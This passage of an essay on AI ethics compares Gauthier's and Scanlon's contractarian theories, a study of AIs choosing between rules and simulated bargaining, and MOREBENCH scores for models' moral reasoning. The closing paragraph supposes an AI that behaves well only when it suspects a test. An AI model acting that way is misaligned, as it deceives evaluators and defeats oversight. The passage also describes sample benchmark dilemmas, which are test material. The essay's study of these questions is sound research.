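The best arrangement is the one with the largest product of gains. In the 100-unit example, with baselines of 40, 20 and 0, giving everything to the producers scores 20 × 20 × 0 = 0. D therefore never ends up with nothing if some division benefits all three. If gains are measured simply in units, each person gains 13⅓, which isn't enough to keep D alive. But suppose D gains nothing from any share below 20, since D would die anyway. The best division is then 50 for A, 30 for B and 20 for D, which scores 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000. Under a standard of mutual benefit, D can thus get exactly the 20 units needed to survive.

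It does so because D is on the list of agents. If only A and B were on the list, the formula would select 60 and 40, and D would starve. The formula doesn't determine who belongs on the list. Levine and colleagues include everyone the decision affects, which is a humane choice, but a self-interested A would have no reason to make it.

Bargaining power also still affects the outcome through the baselines. Once A has her plough and can produce 70 units alone, only 10 units remain to share, so no division can keep D alive and leave both producers better off than they would be alone. A designer who had chosen reasonable rejection instead could still tell the AI to feed D.

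Working out an ideal bargain takes time and computing power, so Levine and colleagues want AIs to use shortcuts when the stakes are low. They tested this on 240 invented cases of the sort an AI assistant might face. In one, the AI must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it can't reach them to ask. In half the cases, following the usual rule gave the same answer as imagining a negotiation, while in the other half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved.

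When told to follow rules, the models answered quickly but did badly on the hard cases. When told to simulate a negotiation, they got nearly everything right but produced the longest answers. When allowed to choose between the two methods, they were fairly accurate and used a moderate amount of computation. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves on the basis of mutual benefit, so the test shows that models can apply this standard when asked, but it isn't evidence that the standard is right.

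Both proposals concern norms that designers would give an AI, not norms it would work out from some other goal. If the designers succeeded, the AI would protect D because they had given it a goal that included D. Neither proposal gives the pi calculator a reason to protect D. The designers are therefore left to explain why anyone should protect D, and their customers are more likely to be people like A and B.

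### Applying a theory and being moved by it

Tests of how well AI models reason about morality may seem to show whether designers are succeeding. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is one such test, made up of 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one, a climber on a Himalayan research expedition shows signs of altitude sickness, and the leader must decide whether to turn back and lose the data. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted each from −3 to +3. A response about the climb gains points for recognising that the climber's condition endangers the others too, and loses points for recommending that the team leave him behind with a colleague. Another AI model marks the responses.

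A separate set of 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five moral theories, tests whether models can reason within a given theory. The experts wrote each marking scheme from a short definition of the theory. The definition for Gauthier includes a version of the proviso, and the one for Scanlon includes the refusal to combine objections.

The researchers tested 14 models and scored both their final answers and their "thinking traces", the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. A perfect response would score 100.

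| | Gauthier's theory | Scanlon's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Average for thinking traces | 56.7 | 62.6 |
| Range for thinking traces | 27.3–72.2 | 41.3–72.0 |
| Average for final answers | 68.8 | 73.1 |
| Range for final answers | 55.0–78.3 | 62.9–79.4 |

The models did somewhat better with Scanlon's theory than with Gauthier's, but small differences mean little because the dilemmas and marking schemes varied between theories and the marking model did not always agree with human experts. The scores for thinking traces are especially hard to compare, because some companies release only summaries of the traces. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.8 for its trace under Gauthier's theory and 67.3 for its final answer. The models date from 2025, and several already have more capable successors.

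Better scores would not show that a model cared about justifying itself to D. The same models reasoned as Gauthier would about one dilemma and as Scanlon would about another, because the researchers had asked them to. The two theories disagree about whether anyone owes D food, so a model can't follow both when deciding what to do about D. A barrister's skill at arguing either side of a case likewise doesn't reveal which side she believes.

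*MOREBENCH* also compared the models' scores with how they prioritized 16 values, such as truthfulness and care, in a different set of dilemmas. None of these values had a statistically significant correlation with the quality of moral reasoning. This is consistent with the view that skill and motive are separate, but the evidence is weak. With only 14 models, a correlation would have to be above roughly 0.5 to count as significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

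A further experiment tested whether the models' reasoning affects their choices. The researchers took 30 dilemmas, recorded what three models chose, and replaced each model's own reasoning with an argument by a human expert. The models changed their answers less than 10 per cent of the time when the expert argued for their original choice, and between 81 and 92 per cent of the time when the expert argued for the opposite choice. The researchers conclude that the written reasoning does affect what models decide. That makes good moral reasoning worth having in a model, but it also suggests that these models had no firm commitment to their original choices. However, the dilemmas were difficult, and a reasonable person might also change her mind about many of them after reading a good argument.

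Better evidence would come from what an AI does when it could gain by neglecting someone like D and believes nobody will find out. Silvers and Francis proposed much the same test for people. The test is harder to use on an AI that knows people test AIs, because an AI with no concern for D would have an instrumental reason to feed D whenever it suspected a test.
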